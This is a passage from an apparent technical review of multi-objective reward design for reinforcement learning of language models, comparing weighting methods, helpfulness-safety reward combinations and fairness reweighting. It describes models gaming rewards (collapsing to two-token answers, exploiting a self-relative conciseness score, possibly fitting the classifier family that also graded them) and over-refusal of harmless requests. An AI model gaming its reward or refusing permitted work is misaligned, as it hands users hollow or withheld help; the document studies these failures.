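When the weights are equal, fairness falls while the total reward rises, so a developer who watches only the total sees steady progress. Setting the fairness weight to 0, which is the same as having no fairness term, makes fairness fall twice as fast. An objective that nobody measures therefore rises or falls according to its covariance with the terms in the reward.

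Lu and Jiang observed that objectives left out of the reward could rise or fall. When they rewarded a small model only for correct mathematics answers, its score for clear step-by-step layout rose from 0.03 to 0.89. Rewarded only for brevity, the model ended up writing two-token answers, none of them correct.

In the fairness example, any weight between 2 and 4.5 lets both objectives rise. Separate normalization, as in GDPO, amounts to a weight of 3 here, so it would work. Weights that raise every objective exist for any number of terms, unless some weighted mix of the terms is the same for every answer. But the range of these weights moves as the policy changes. Suppose that later in training most answers are right, so the variance of accuracy has shrunk to 0.01, and the covariance is now −0.008. Both objectives then rise only for weights between 0.8 and 1.25, and a weight of 3, which used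 to raise both, now lowers accuracy. With a fixed weight, an objective can therefore rise at first and decline later.

### The nine methods

The simplest method, which Lu and Jiang call Linear, is a weighted sum with fixed equal weights.

Four methods adapt the weights on the reward terms. The Lagrangian method, which Dai and colleagues used in Safe RLHF, here treats accuracy as the main goal and sets a minimum average for each other objective. Tchebycheff scalarization moves weight towards objectives that are far below their best score so far. Dynamic weighting, from Lu's earlier work with colleagues at Amazon, favours objectives whose updates are large and help the other objectives. PAMA adapts an idea from MGDA so that it needs less computation, choosing weights that make the combined update as small as possible.

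The remaining four methods balance gradients. An objective's gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest. MGDA computes one gradient per objective and takes their shortest weighted average, because a small step in that direction lowers none of the objectives. GradNorm adjusts the sizes of the gradients so that slow-learning objectives get a larger share. Nash-MTL treats the update as a bargaining game between the objectives. FAMO approximates this balancing without computing a separate gradient for each objective, by shifting weight to the objectives that improved least in the last step.

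The main test used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 300 for training and 100 for testing. The reward had the same three terms as Lu's earlier work, each scored 0 or 1. Accuracy required the right final answer. Clarity required a marked final answer and signs of step-by-step structure, such as two list items or two words like "first" and "then". Conciseness required an answer shorter than the average of all training answers so far, so the limit fell as the model's answers got shorter.

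Lu and Jiang tested the nine methods and their own method, COVER, on three models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the base version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. They count a run as showing interference if one objective falls from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another improves after that peak.

### Accuracy against brevity

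By this rule, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. On those models, every one of the nine methods except PAMA lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy from its peak, and MGDA lost 42 on the base version. PAMA's result is not much of a success, because it barely changed the instruction-tuned model's answers. On Qwen3, only the fixed equal weights caused interference. Lu and Jiang used a training algorithm called REINFORCE++ for these runs and switched off its limit on updates. With GRPO, which kept the limit, 21 of 30 runs showed interference.

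The 30 runs are single runs, and Lu and Jiang chose the 15% threshold after seeing where the results of some other runs fell. Their stronger evidence is a set of experiments on the Qwen2.5 base model, each repeated three times:

| Rewarded objectives | Accuracy | Clarity | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 tokens |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 tokens |
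| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 tokens |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 tokens |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 tokens |

Accuracy ended at 0.535 when it was the only objective and at 0.359 when there were three. It fell 0.059 from its peak when trained alone and 0.141 when trained with the other two, so most of the decline came from training the objectives together and part came from the general instability of this kind of training.

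Training on accuracy alone produced most of the gain in clarity. Adding the clarity and conciseness terms mainly shortened answers, from 505 tokens to 113. The reward may have favored giving up some accuracy for shorter answers. The three scores add up to about 2.32 for the model trained on all three and 2.03 for the model trained on accuracy alone, though the comparison is rough because each run measures conciseness against its own past answers. If the less accurate model is better by the reward it was given, optimizing that reward better won't recover the accuracy, and the developer has to change the reward.

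Lu and Jiang see less of a built-in conflict, because the gradients of the three objectives seldom opposed each other and some models improved on everything. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters went from 31% to 80% accuracy on MATH-500 while its answers shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 650. Such improvements are better evidence than the gradients. Gradients at right angles mean only that neither objective is helping or hurting the other at that moment, not that a weaker model can solve hard problems in 113 tokens. The other four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters shortened their answers to about 100 tokens, and none kept its best accuracy. Ministral-8B's accuracy fell from 74% to 51%.

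In a starker case, Lu and Jiang scored summaries of news articles on coverage, roughly the share of a reference summary's words that the model reproduced, and on faithfulness, roughly the share of the model's words that came from the reference. When coverage, faithfulness and conciseness were weighted equally, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794, because the few words the model still wrote were very likely to appear in the reference. The sum of the three scores rose from about 1.40 to 1.79. In a programming test, the model's programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed fell from 56.5% to 42.4%.

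*ProMORNA* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model that designs messenger RNA. The reward was a weighted sum of five metrics. Predicted stability and translation efficiency dominated the sum early in training, and they improved while all the other metrics got worse. The policy moved so far from its starting point that training collapsed. Normalizing each metric separately and adding some damping kept training stable.

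### Results on instruction following

The methods differed most on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check. Lu and Jiang added a conciseness score and a "helpfulness" score that was really a word count, with full marks at 150 words. The table gives final averages over three runs:

| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
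| Dynamic | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 |
| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 |
| Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

None of the adaptive methods beat fixed equal weights on all three scores. Tchebycheff scalarization ended with one-token answers and PAMA with answers of the maximum length. MGDA scored almost perfectly on both length and conciseness, which is possible because "concise" here means shorter than the model's own earlier answers.

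Fixed weights had a large effect on this task, but not in the experiments with a 4,000-token limit. Increasing the weight on helpfulness from 0.33 to 0.45 raised the helpfulness score from 0.715 to 0.954 and lowered the instruction-following score from 0.693 to 0.626.

### What the covariance law leaves unexplained

Lu and Jiang also checked whether negative covariance predicted which objectives would decline. Their best supporting case is helpfulness on IFEval, which ended 0.04 below its starting value, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. Its covariance with the total was negative on 42% of prompts, but the law concerns the average covariance over prompts, which was slightly positive, so the law predicts a small rise.

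Negative covariance explains the larger declines even less well. Accuracy on MATH-500, the pass rate of programs and coverage in summaries all fell, although each had a negative covariance on fewer than 2% of prompts. On a safety dataset, the word-count score rose from 0.39 to 0.72 even though its average covariance was slightly negative.

Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatches to the law covering only one small update. That can't be the whole explanation, because an objective that rose with every update would also rise over the whole run. The mismatches may come partly from the law's approximation that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. Real training changes shared parameters, so an update for one prompt also changes the answers to others. The covariances may also have come from training problems and the declines from test problems. Each MATH-500 run went through the same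 300 problems dozens of times, so accuracy could have kept rising on those problems while it fell on new ones. The experiments don't separate these possible causes.

Nor does the law explain why Qwen2.5 models lose accuracy when Qwen3 models mostly don't. For this Lu and Jiang turn to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, an inequality that prevents training from stalling far below the best possible total. Their version is useful only if

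p* / (1 − p*) × s* × γ > 2Bσ

Here p* is the model's probability of producing the best answer, s* is that answer's score, and B is an upper limit on scores. σ measures how strongly the parameters affect the model's choice of the next token, and γ is larger when the gradients for an answer's tokens point in the same direction. The idea is that a model learns more reliably if it already has a good chance of producing the best answer.

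However, this inequality cannot hold under the theorem's assumptions, which include that no token ever has a probability above 1 − ε. For a one-token answer, p*/(1 − p*) is then at most (1 − ε)/ε, and γ is at most about εσ. Since s* cannot exceed B, the left side is at most about (1 − ε)Bσ, which is less than half of what the inequality needs, and the shortfall is larger for longer answers. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about any model, and the difference between the Qwen families is still unexplained.

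### COVER

Lu and Jiang built COVER, short for Covariance-floor Enforced Reweighting, on the covariance law. After each update it computes the covariance between each objective's scores and the advantages that drove the update, and it keeps a moving average. If this average is below a target, COVER multiplies the objective's weight by

e^(0.05 × shortfall)

A shortfall of 0.1 raises the weight by about 0.5% per step, or 65% over 100 steps. COVER never lowers a weight, but an objective's share of the total shrinks when other weights grow.

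COVER showed no advantage over equal weights in the repeated runs, where it ended at 0.353 and equal weights ended at 0.359. In the single-run comparison, accuracy on the Qwen2.5 base model had fallen only 4 points from its peak with COVER, compared with 14 under equal weights.

A clearer gain appeared only when Lu and Jiang raised the target covariance for accuracy to 0.40, far above its usual range of 0.05 to 0.16. Final accuracy then rose from 0.358 to 0.435, and answers grew from 116 tokens to 189. Because the covariance never reached the target, COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until it made up 74% of the total. COVER was therefore hardly responding to the covariance, and a fixed weight of 74% might have done as well. Lu and Jiang compared COVER with fixed weights only on IFEval, where holding the weights at COVER's averages gave worse instruction following (0.676 against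 0.714) but better helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729).

COVER slowed the gradual decline in programming, where the pass rate fell by 9 points instead of 14. It did not stop the collapse in summarization, where coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps. In that time, COVER had raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but a target of 0.20 gave 0.276, with very large differences between runs.

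A low covariance can also mean that the model has nothing left to learn on an objective. In the safety experiment, a classifier for toxic language scored harmlessness at 0.999 before training began. The scores hardly varied, so their covariance was almost zero, and COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, to about 70% of the total. The rule from Wang and colleagues would have avoided this waste because it lowers the weight on a nearly mastered objective. The experiment is also weak evidence about safety, because the classifier detects offensive words and can miss a polite answer that helps with a crime.

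### Earlier claims for dynamic weighting

In 2025 Lu and colleagues had reported that adjusting weights during training consistently beat fixed weights, and in fewer steps. They proposed two methods.

The first keeps the developer's weights and rewards the policy for extending the Pareto front. It uses the hypervolume, which with two objectives is the area of all outcomes that at least one saved version of the model matches or beats. A version that scores 0.8 and 0.5 covers an area of 0.40, and a later one that scores 0.6 and 0.7 adds 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The method then multiplies all rewards in the next batch by

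0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(gain in hypervolume)

which is 0.50 for no gain and 0.68 for a gain of 0.12. Standard GRPO cancels any such common factor, so the method should do nothing there. The GRPO results nevertheless differ from the fixed-weight baselines by up to 1.8 points of accuracy and about 80 tokens, which is presumably how much two equivalent runs can differ by chance.

The second method, which became Dynamic in the later comparison, does change the weights:

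wᵢ ← wᵢ × e^(c × Iᵢ), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

Iᵢ = (gradient of objective i) · (sum of all the gradients)

An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in a similar direction to the others, so the rule can take weight from an objective that needs protection. If we use the covariances from the fairness example in place of the products of gradients, I is 0.07 for accuracy and −0.01 for fairness, so the rule moves weight from fairness to accuracy. COVER, with a target of zero or more, would raise the weight on fairness.

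With GRPO on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the second method reached 83.6% accuracy with 650-token answers, while the best fixed weights needed 831 tokens for the same accuracy. On average across three training algorithms, the second method reached its Pareto front in 6.1 fewer steps, out of about 70. The hypervolume method needed slightly more steps than fixed weights under two of the three algorithms. All these scores are averages over the best versions saved during training, so a decline after the peak would barely show.

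The choice of model probably matters more than the method. Qwen3 was the model family on which most methods avoided interference in the later study. On the Qwen2.5 base model, Lu and Jiang measured final accuracy at 0.361 with dynamic weighting and 0.359 with equal weights. Lu and colleagues had already found limited gains on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shortening answers reduced accuracy.

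Other tests have also found small effects. In tool calling, He and colleagues added a gradient-based weighting method to GRPO, and accuracy rose by 0.9 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model but fell by 0.7 in a 3-billion one. Their own method, which needs no extra gradients, weights each term by its standard deviation divided by its mean. It raised accuracy by 1.0 and 0.1 points respectively. *DVAO* (2026) similarly gives more weight to objectives whose rewards vary more. Neither rule accounts for whether the terms conflict. In the fairness example, accuracy has the larger variance, so weighting by variance would make fairness fall faster.

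The most encouraging result for gradient balancing comes from *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They note that a larger gradient can dominate a smaller one even when the two agree. Their method mixes the plain sum of the gradients with a version in which the ratio of their lengths is replaced by its square root, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. It keeps the overall length of the update unchanged. When the gradients conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other, or trims only the gradient of the less important objective.

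On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised the average helpfulness score to 5.59, compared with 5.11 for GRPO and 5.17 for GDPO. The harmlessness score rose to 6.90, compared with 6.41 for GRPO and 6.44 for GDPO. These gains were much larger than the differences between repeated runs. But the adjustment fades as the gradients approach a right angle. Lu and Jiang found the gradients moving toward a right angle in their mathematics runs, so the adjustment might have done little there.

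Fang and colleagues also report that their method had the highest mathematics accuracy of those they compared, but the gradient rule may not be the only reason. The method compared answer lengths only among correct answers, much like the conditioned reward that had already helped GRPO and GDPO. Its answers to AIME problems averaged 4,613 tokens, against 2,541 for GRPO and 2,255 for GDPO.

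## Helpfulness and safety: a sum, a product or a limit

In a weighted sum, a dangerous answer can still earn a high reward if it is helpful enough, even if an algorithm adjusts the weights during training. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI multiplied the helpfulness and safety scores instead. An older approach sets a limit on harm, and the weight that enforces it is found during training. Both methods make dangerous answers less rewarding, but the model may still give them.

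### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI previously trained its models to answer acceptable requests in full and refuse the rest. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, one worded like an engineering exercise and the other like a request for instructions. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, gave full specifications for the exercise and refused the other prompt. GPT-5 withheld the figures even for the exercise, but referred the user to fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for the equipment's supplier.

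Many questions in biology and computer security are dual-use in this way, because the user may have a good or a bad purpose and the prompt doesn't show which. OpenAI therefore moved the test from the prompt to the answer. For example, its policy on crime used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier to carry out. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not targeted instructions. It should still refuse if the user states an intent to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be acceptable.

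The model first imitates examples of reasoning about the written policy and then choosing a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. Then, in reinforcement learning, two reward models score the final answer to the prompt from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The safety score is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if it is a severe or definite violation, and in between if the violation is minor or borderline. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by clearly refusing and suggesting a safe alternative. The reward is the product of the two scores.

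OpenAI's earlier method, Rule-Based Rewards (2024), was a sum with weights fitted to data. OpenAI developed it for GPT-4, and Yuan and colleagues describe it as a way to trade off helpfulness and safety. It split the safety policy into clauses, used a language model to grade each answer on every clause, and added the weighted grades to an ordinary reward model's score. OpenAI ranked sample answers from ideal to unacceptable and fitted the weights so that the totals reproduced the ranking. Fitting the weights is better than guessing them, but the sum may still rank answers unlike the samples in the wrong order.

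### What multiplication changes

Suppose that one answer is fully helpful and severely unsafe, with scores of 1 and 0, and another is half as helpful and completely safe, with scores of 0.5 and 1. A sum that weights helpfulness three to one gives

unsafe answer: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

safe answer: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625

so training favours the unsafe answer. It does so whenever helpfulness has more than twice the weight of safety. In a product the unsafe answer gets 0 and the safe one 0.5. Exponents that act as weights can't reverse this order, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

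If a bare refusal scores 0 for helpfulness, the product gives it a reward of 0, the same as a dangerous answer. Under GRPO, a group of two dangerous answers and two bare refusals would then have four equal rewards, and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt. The helpfulness score avoids this by giving credit for indirect help. A refusal that gives a reason and offers an alternative might score 0.4 for helpfulness and so receive a reward of 0.4, which gives training a safe answer to reinforce.

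The product also lets greater helpfulness make up for a lower safety score, so it is not a hard limit. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8, while a completely safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.7 gets only 0.7. Squaring the safety score would lower the first reward to 0.64 and reverse the order, but a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.9 would still get 0.81 and beat the completely safe one. To exclude such answers, the developer would need a safety threshold, as in a conditioned reward. OpenAI may not want one here, since 0.8 on its scale means a minor or borderline violation, which a little more help may justify.

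The same arithmetic is more worrying when the risk is a severe violation. Training maximizes the average reward. Suppose that full answers to some prompt are perfectly safe four times in five and severely unsafe the fifth time. Answering in full then earns 0.8 on average, which again beats the cautious 0.7. If the policy can tell the bad cases apart, training will teach it to avoid them. If it can't, training will favor answering in full, because a severe violation loses no more than the reward a good answer would have earned.

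### What OpenAI measured

The controlled experiment compared two models that OpenAI trained with a recipe similar to that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The only difference was that one model had refusal training and the other had the same amount of safe-completion training. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit activity.

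With safe-completion training, the model gave more safe answers to dual-use prompts and about the same number to benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and on malicious prompts they scored more than one point higher on the four-point helpfulness scale. OpenAI also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, which was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and more helpful on every kind of prompt. Those two models also differ in design, data and general ability, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the training method.

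The large gain on malicious prompts is less impressive given the scoring scale, which gives 1 point to a bare refusal, 2 to a response that offers safety advice and 3 to one that suggests concrete alternatives. A model that learned only to explain its refusals would gain a full point. The helpfulness averages also include only answers that the judge marked safe, so each model's average covers a different set of answers.

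Human reviewers provide a useful check, because they didn't see OpenAI's policy and compared the two models' answers to the same prompts. OpenAI gave 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour to between three and five reviewers each:

| Comparison | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
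| Released models | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| | Safe completion (GPT-5) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers in the controlled experiment and half as many in the comparison of released models.

The unsafe answers that remained also tended to be less harmful. OpenAI graded the severity of each unsafe answer to 620 prompts related to biological weapons, including some harmless prompts that only looked dangerous. For o3, 42.7% of the unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training left the rate of unsafe answers on these prompts about the same and raised helpfulness by roughly half a point.

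The safe-completion model had one small regression in the controlled experiment, giving unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious prompts about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor. One would expect this when the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, because a helpful answer with a minor violation can score higher than a safer, less helpful one. Other parts of the training could also be responsible.

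None of these tests compares a product with a sum. The controlled experiment changed the imitation examples along with the reward, and the new reward also gave credit for good refusals. A weighted sum of the same two scores might have produced much of the improvement. The evidence supports these changes as a combination, and the case for multiplication itself is based on the arithmetic.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also moves away from bare refusals by training models to give explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method adjusts a model's internal activity as the model writes, changing only what a refusal offers and not the decision to refuse.

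### A limit with a learned weight

In 2023, Dai and colleagues proposed a different solution, Safe RLHF, which limits the average harm score of the policy's answers and learns the weight on harm, the multiplier λ, during training.

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier, which moves according to a running average of the cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives the rule for the multiplier. With the limit written out, it is

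ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

where α is a step size. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which presents a dataset for this kind of training, divides the combined objective, reward minus λ times cost, by 1 + λ. Helpfulness then has a share of 1/(1 + λ) and harm a share of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 they count equally, and at λ = 3 harm has three-quarters of the weight. The division stops the updates from growing as the multiplier rises.

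This leaves the developer one less choice to make, but the step size and the scale of the costs still matter. Because λ also appears on the right side of the update rule, a small multiplier changes slowly. With a step size of 0.1 and an average cost that stays 0.5 over the limit, a multiplier of 0.05 needs about 380 updates to reach 1, but only 16 more to pass 4. A policy that has long been safe could therefore become harmful well before the weight on harm rises enough to correct it, and the weight could then rise too far.

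Agnihotri (2025) notes in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a doctoral thesis on learning under constraints, that methods with multipliers often oscillate or satisfy their limits only weakly. The thesis also maximizes one objective and sets minimum levels for the others, but uses a different algorithm to enforce them. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit. This removes the cause of the oscillation, but the developer again has to choose a number, and if the penalty is too small, the policy will score higher by breaking the limit.

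### When safe answers offset dangerous ones

A more basic objection is that the limit applies to an average. Suppose nine answers are clearly safe, with a cost of −1 each, and one is dangerous, with a cost of 8. The average is −0.1, so the policy meets a limit of zero despite the dangerous answer. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation".

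Results from a rival method show how large the effect can be. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in several ways and scored it with Safe RLHF's own reward and cost models. Harmlessness here is the cost with its sign reversed:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
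| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

Before reinforcement training, the average cost was −1.78 even though 31% of the answers were harmful. If the limit was zero, as in Li and colleagues' statement of the problem, the model already met it, so there was no violation to raise the multiplier. Safe RLHF then made the model more helpful and kept the average cost below zero, as the limit required, but the share of harmful answers stayed about the same.

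Li and colleagues criticize Safe RLHF for often producing harmless but unhelpful answers, but their table doesn't show this. The model that refused most prompts was the one they trained only for harmlessness. Their own method rescales the gradients of the two objectives and then balances them, much like the gradient-balancing methods in the nine-way comparison. It did better than Safe RLHF on both scores in their table. A stricter limit might have helped Safe RLHF too.

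Rectified Policy Optimization fixes the averaging directly by counting only the harmful part of each cost:

average of max(cost, 0) ≤ 0

No term in this average is negative, so the average is zero only if every answer has a cost of zero or less. In the example of ten answers, it is 0.8, so the policy fails. In experiments on models that already met the ordinary average limit, training with that limit did not make them safer, and they still often gave unsafe answers. Training with the stricter limit reduced the number of unsafe answers.

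This fix works only if a cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. Comparisons between answers can't set that boundary, because they give only relative costs. The dataset that Li and colleagues used also labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the cost model can use those labels to set its zero. But the cost model still makes mistakes, and a dangerous answer that it scores at −1 passes the strict limit as easily as the average limit.

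*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) accounts for the possibility that a policy passes a safety test by chance. Suppose that the average harm score must be below zero, and that 400 test answers have an average of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 0.1, so an approximate 95% upper bound on the true average is −0.1 + 1.645 × 0.1 ≈ 0.06. A test that requires this bound to be below zero rejects the policy, although the measured average is acceptable. The method aims for this sort of guarantee, but only for average harm, so safe answers can still offset dangerous ones.

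*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes RAD (2026) as a successor to Safe RLHF that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. RAD requires one distribution to dominate another, which in the simplest version means that the share of answers above any given level of harm must be no larger than in a reference distribution. A policy then can't compensate for a very harmful answer by making safe answers even safer. The protection depends on the reference, though. If one answer in a thousand is severely harmful there, the policy may produce such answers at the same rate.

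### A veto on unsafe conversations

A developer can also handle violations outside the reward by checking each rollout for them. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* does this for an agent that looks after people with dementia. The agent, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, holds conversations of up to ten turns with a simulated patient, who might, for example, insist that they have already taken their medicine. A judge model gives up to 8 points for progress on the care task, 8 for the agent's manner and 4 for the patient's state at the end. Changes in the patient's distress and resistance during the conversation add or subtract points. A separate check tests for serious violations, such as letting a confused patient go outside alone late at night.

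The paper's GRPO baseline subtracts 5 points for a safety violation, but high scores elsewhere can offset this penalty. An unsafe conversation with scores of 8, 6 and 3 receives a reward of 17 − 5 = 12, while a safe one with scores of 5, 4 and 2 receives 11.

The paper argues that GDPO has the same problem, because an unsafe conversation with a task score of 8 could get a higher advantage than a safe one with 5. This is possible, but the 3-point lead in task score is probably not enough by itself. If a share p of the rollouts contains a violation, normalization separates safe and unsafe rollouts by 1/√(p(1 − p)) on the safety term, which is 3.3 when one rollout in ten is unsafe and never less than 2. The paper gives the variance of the task score as about 4, so a 3-point lead becomes 1.5 after normalization. The unsafe conversation would also need to be ahead on other terms, which is easier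 when violations are common.

The paper's own method ranks the rollouts on each of five terms, rescales the ranks to run from −1 to 1, and adds them up. It then applies a veto:

advantage = sum of the ranks if there is no violation, and −16 otherwise

A safe rollout can never score below −5, so every unsafe rollout ranks below every safe one. The penalty still applies when all ten rollouts for a prompt are unsafe. Each rollout gets −16 and becomes less likely, whereas ordinary normalization would turn ten identical safety scores into zeros.

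A very large penalty inside GRPO's sum would also put unsafe rollouts last, but it would drown out the other scores. If one rollout in ten falls 30 points behind the rest, the group's standard deviation is about 9, and a difference of 2 points between two safe rollouts shrinks to about 0.2 after normalization. Applying the veto after the ranking avoids this. The results were as follows:

| Training | Quality of care | Conversations with a violation |
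|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 22.4% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Full method without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Full method | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto removed roughly two-thirds of the remaining violations with or without the other changes. It slightly reduced the quality of care when added to GDPO, but did not visibly reduce it in the full method, which also rewards the agent for calming the patient from one turn to the next. The paper includes no test of GRPO with a penalty larger than 5, so part of the gap between GRPO and the full method may come from a penalty that was too small.

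The figure of 2.1% is less certain than it looks. In a separate check on 2,000 conversations with the finished agent, two judges from different model families disagreed about safety in 47, more than the 42 violations that a rate of 2.1% would imply. The paper reports their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 47 disagreements, that value is possible only if the judges flagged about 10% of the conversations, far above 2.1%. The rates in the table came from a third judge, which rated every method, so the ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the rates themselves. All the patients were simulated.

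### Paying the model to answer harmless questions

A strong penalty for harm encourages a model to refuse, as happened with the Mistral model that refused most prompts. Over-refusal means turning down a harmless request because it looks dangerous. For example, one model with safety fine-tuning refused to answer "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" because it reasoned that the question might involve harassment. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. Their reward includes a separate term that rewards answering.

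Their model can look up rules in a safety document when it thinks it needs them. The reward for its answer depends on whether the prompt is harmful or only sounds sensitive:

| Response | Harmful prompt | Harmless but sensitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, and answers the question | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safe refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe, and answers the question | 0 | 1.0 |

Each faulty lookup lowers the reward by 0.4, and faking a rule lookup reduces the total reward to zero. Refusing a harmless question loses two-thirds of the reward. But because the helpfulness and safety rewards are added, an unsafe answer to a sensitive prompt gets twice the reward of a safe refusal. Multiplying them would prevent this. Adding them is tolerable only because the researchers have already sorted the prompts and expect few dangerous answers to the harmless ones. OpenAI's reward was meant for prompts that nobody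 can sort with confidence.

The researchers trained three Qwen3 models, first on example conversations and then by reinforcement. The table gives averages over five safety tests and five over-refusal tests:

| Parameters | Safe before | Safe after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 65.7% | 98.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 8 billion | 68.9% | 99.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
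| 14 billion | 73.8% | 98.6% | 5.9% | 5.8% |

Safety rose by 24.8 to 33.2 points, and over-refusal did not increase. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the imitation stage alone raised safety to 97.2% but also raised over-refusal to 15.0%. Reinforcement learning then lowered over-refusal to 4.3%. We would expect this pattern if the reward for answering works.

The improvement is probably somewhat overstated. The same family of safety classifiers supplied the reward and scored the final tests, so the model may have learned to produce whatever those classifiers score highly. Over-refusal fell most, from 43.8% to 5.2%, on a harder set from the benchmark that also supplied the sensitive training prompts. On the other four tests, the average fell from 7.8% to 4.1%.

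The reward alone was also not sufficient. When the researchers used reinforcement without the imitation stage or the rule lookups, safety was more than 10 points lower at all three model sizes. The full training modestly reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems to 92.5%, compared with 96.8% for the untrained model with access to the rules.

In a further experiment, a small extra term had a large effect. The 4-billion-parameter model tended to look up rules too often, so Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from its reward for each lookup on sensitive prompts, where a good answer received 1.5. Within 50 training steps, the model had stopped looking up rules on those prompts. The likely reason is again GRPO's normalization, which turns even a difference of 0.1 into full-size advantages when every rollout for a prompt is otherwise equally good. With the penalty,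 safety fell from 99.1% to 98.7%, over-refusal rose from 4.4% to 5.5%, and average accuracy on general reasoning tests fell from 76.5% to 74.5%.

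## Medical diagnosis: accuracy across patient groups

A gap in accuracy between patient groups is hard to put into a reward, because each reward goes to one answer about one patient. *FairGRPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how much the answers about each patient count in training. The reward itself leaves out fairness and gives the models, which read medical images, 1 point for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. A 2026 revision of the paper renamed the method EQPO. The team is not the one behind Safe RLHF.

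### Why a reward for accuracy can favour the majority

Each model trained on seven public datasets at once, covering chest X-rays, brain scans, mammograms, lung ultrasound and three collections of skin images. About 80% of the 267,000 training images are chest X-rays from one American hospital, and only 266 are lung ultrasounds. GRPO weights every image equally, so a group with more images produces more updates. Over time the model may specialize in the patients who appear most often in the data.

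This harms the minority only if the model must learn different things for each group. If a disease looks the same in a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old, learning to spot it in one helps the model spot it in the other. But skin, breast tissue and bone change with age, so the model probably needs to learn some features specific to each age group.

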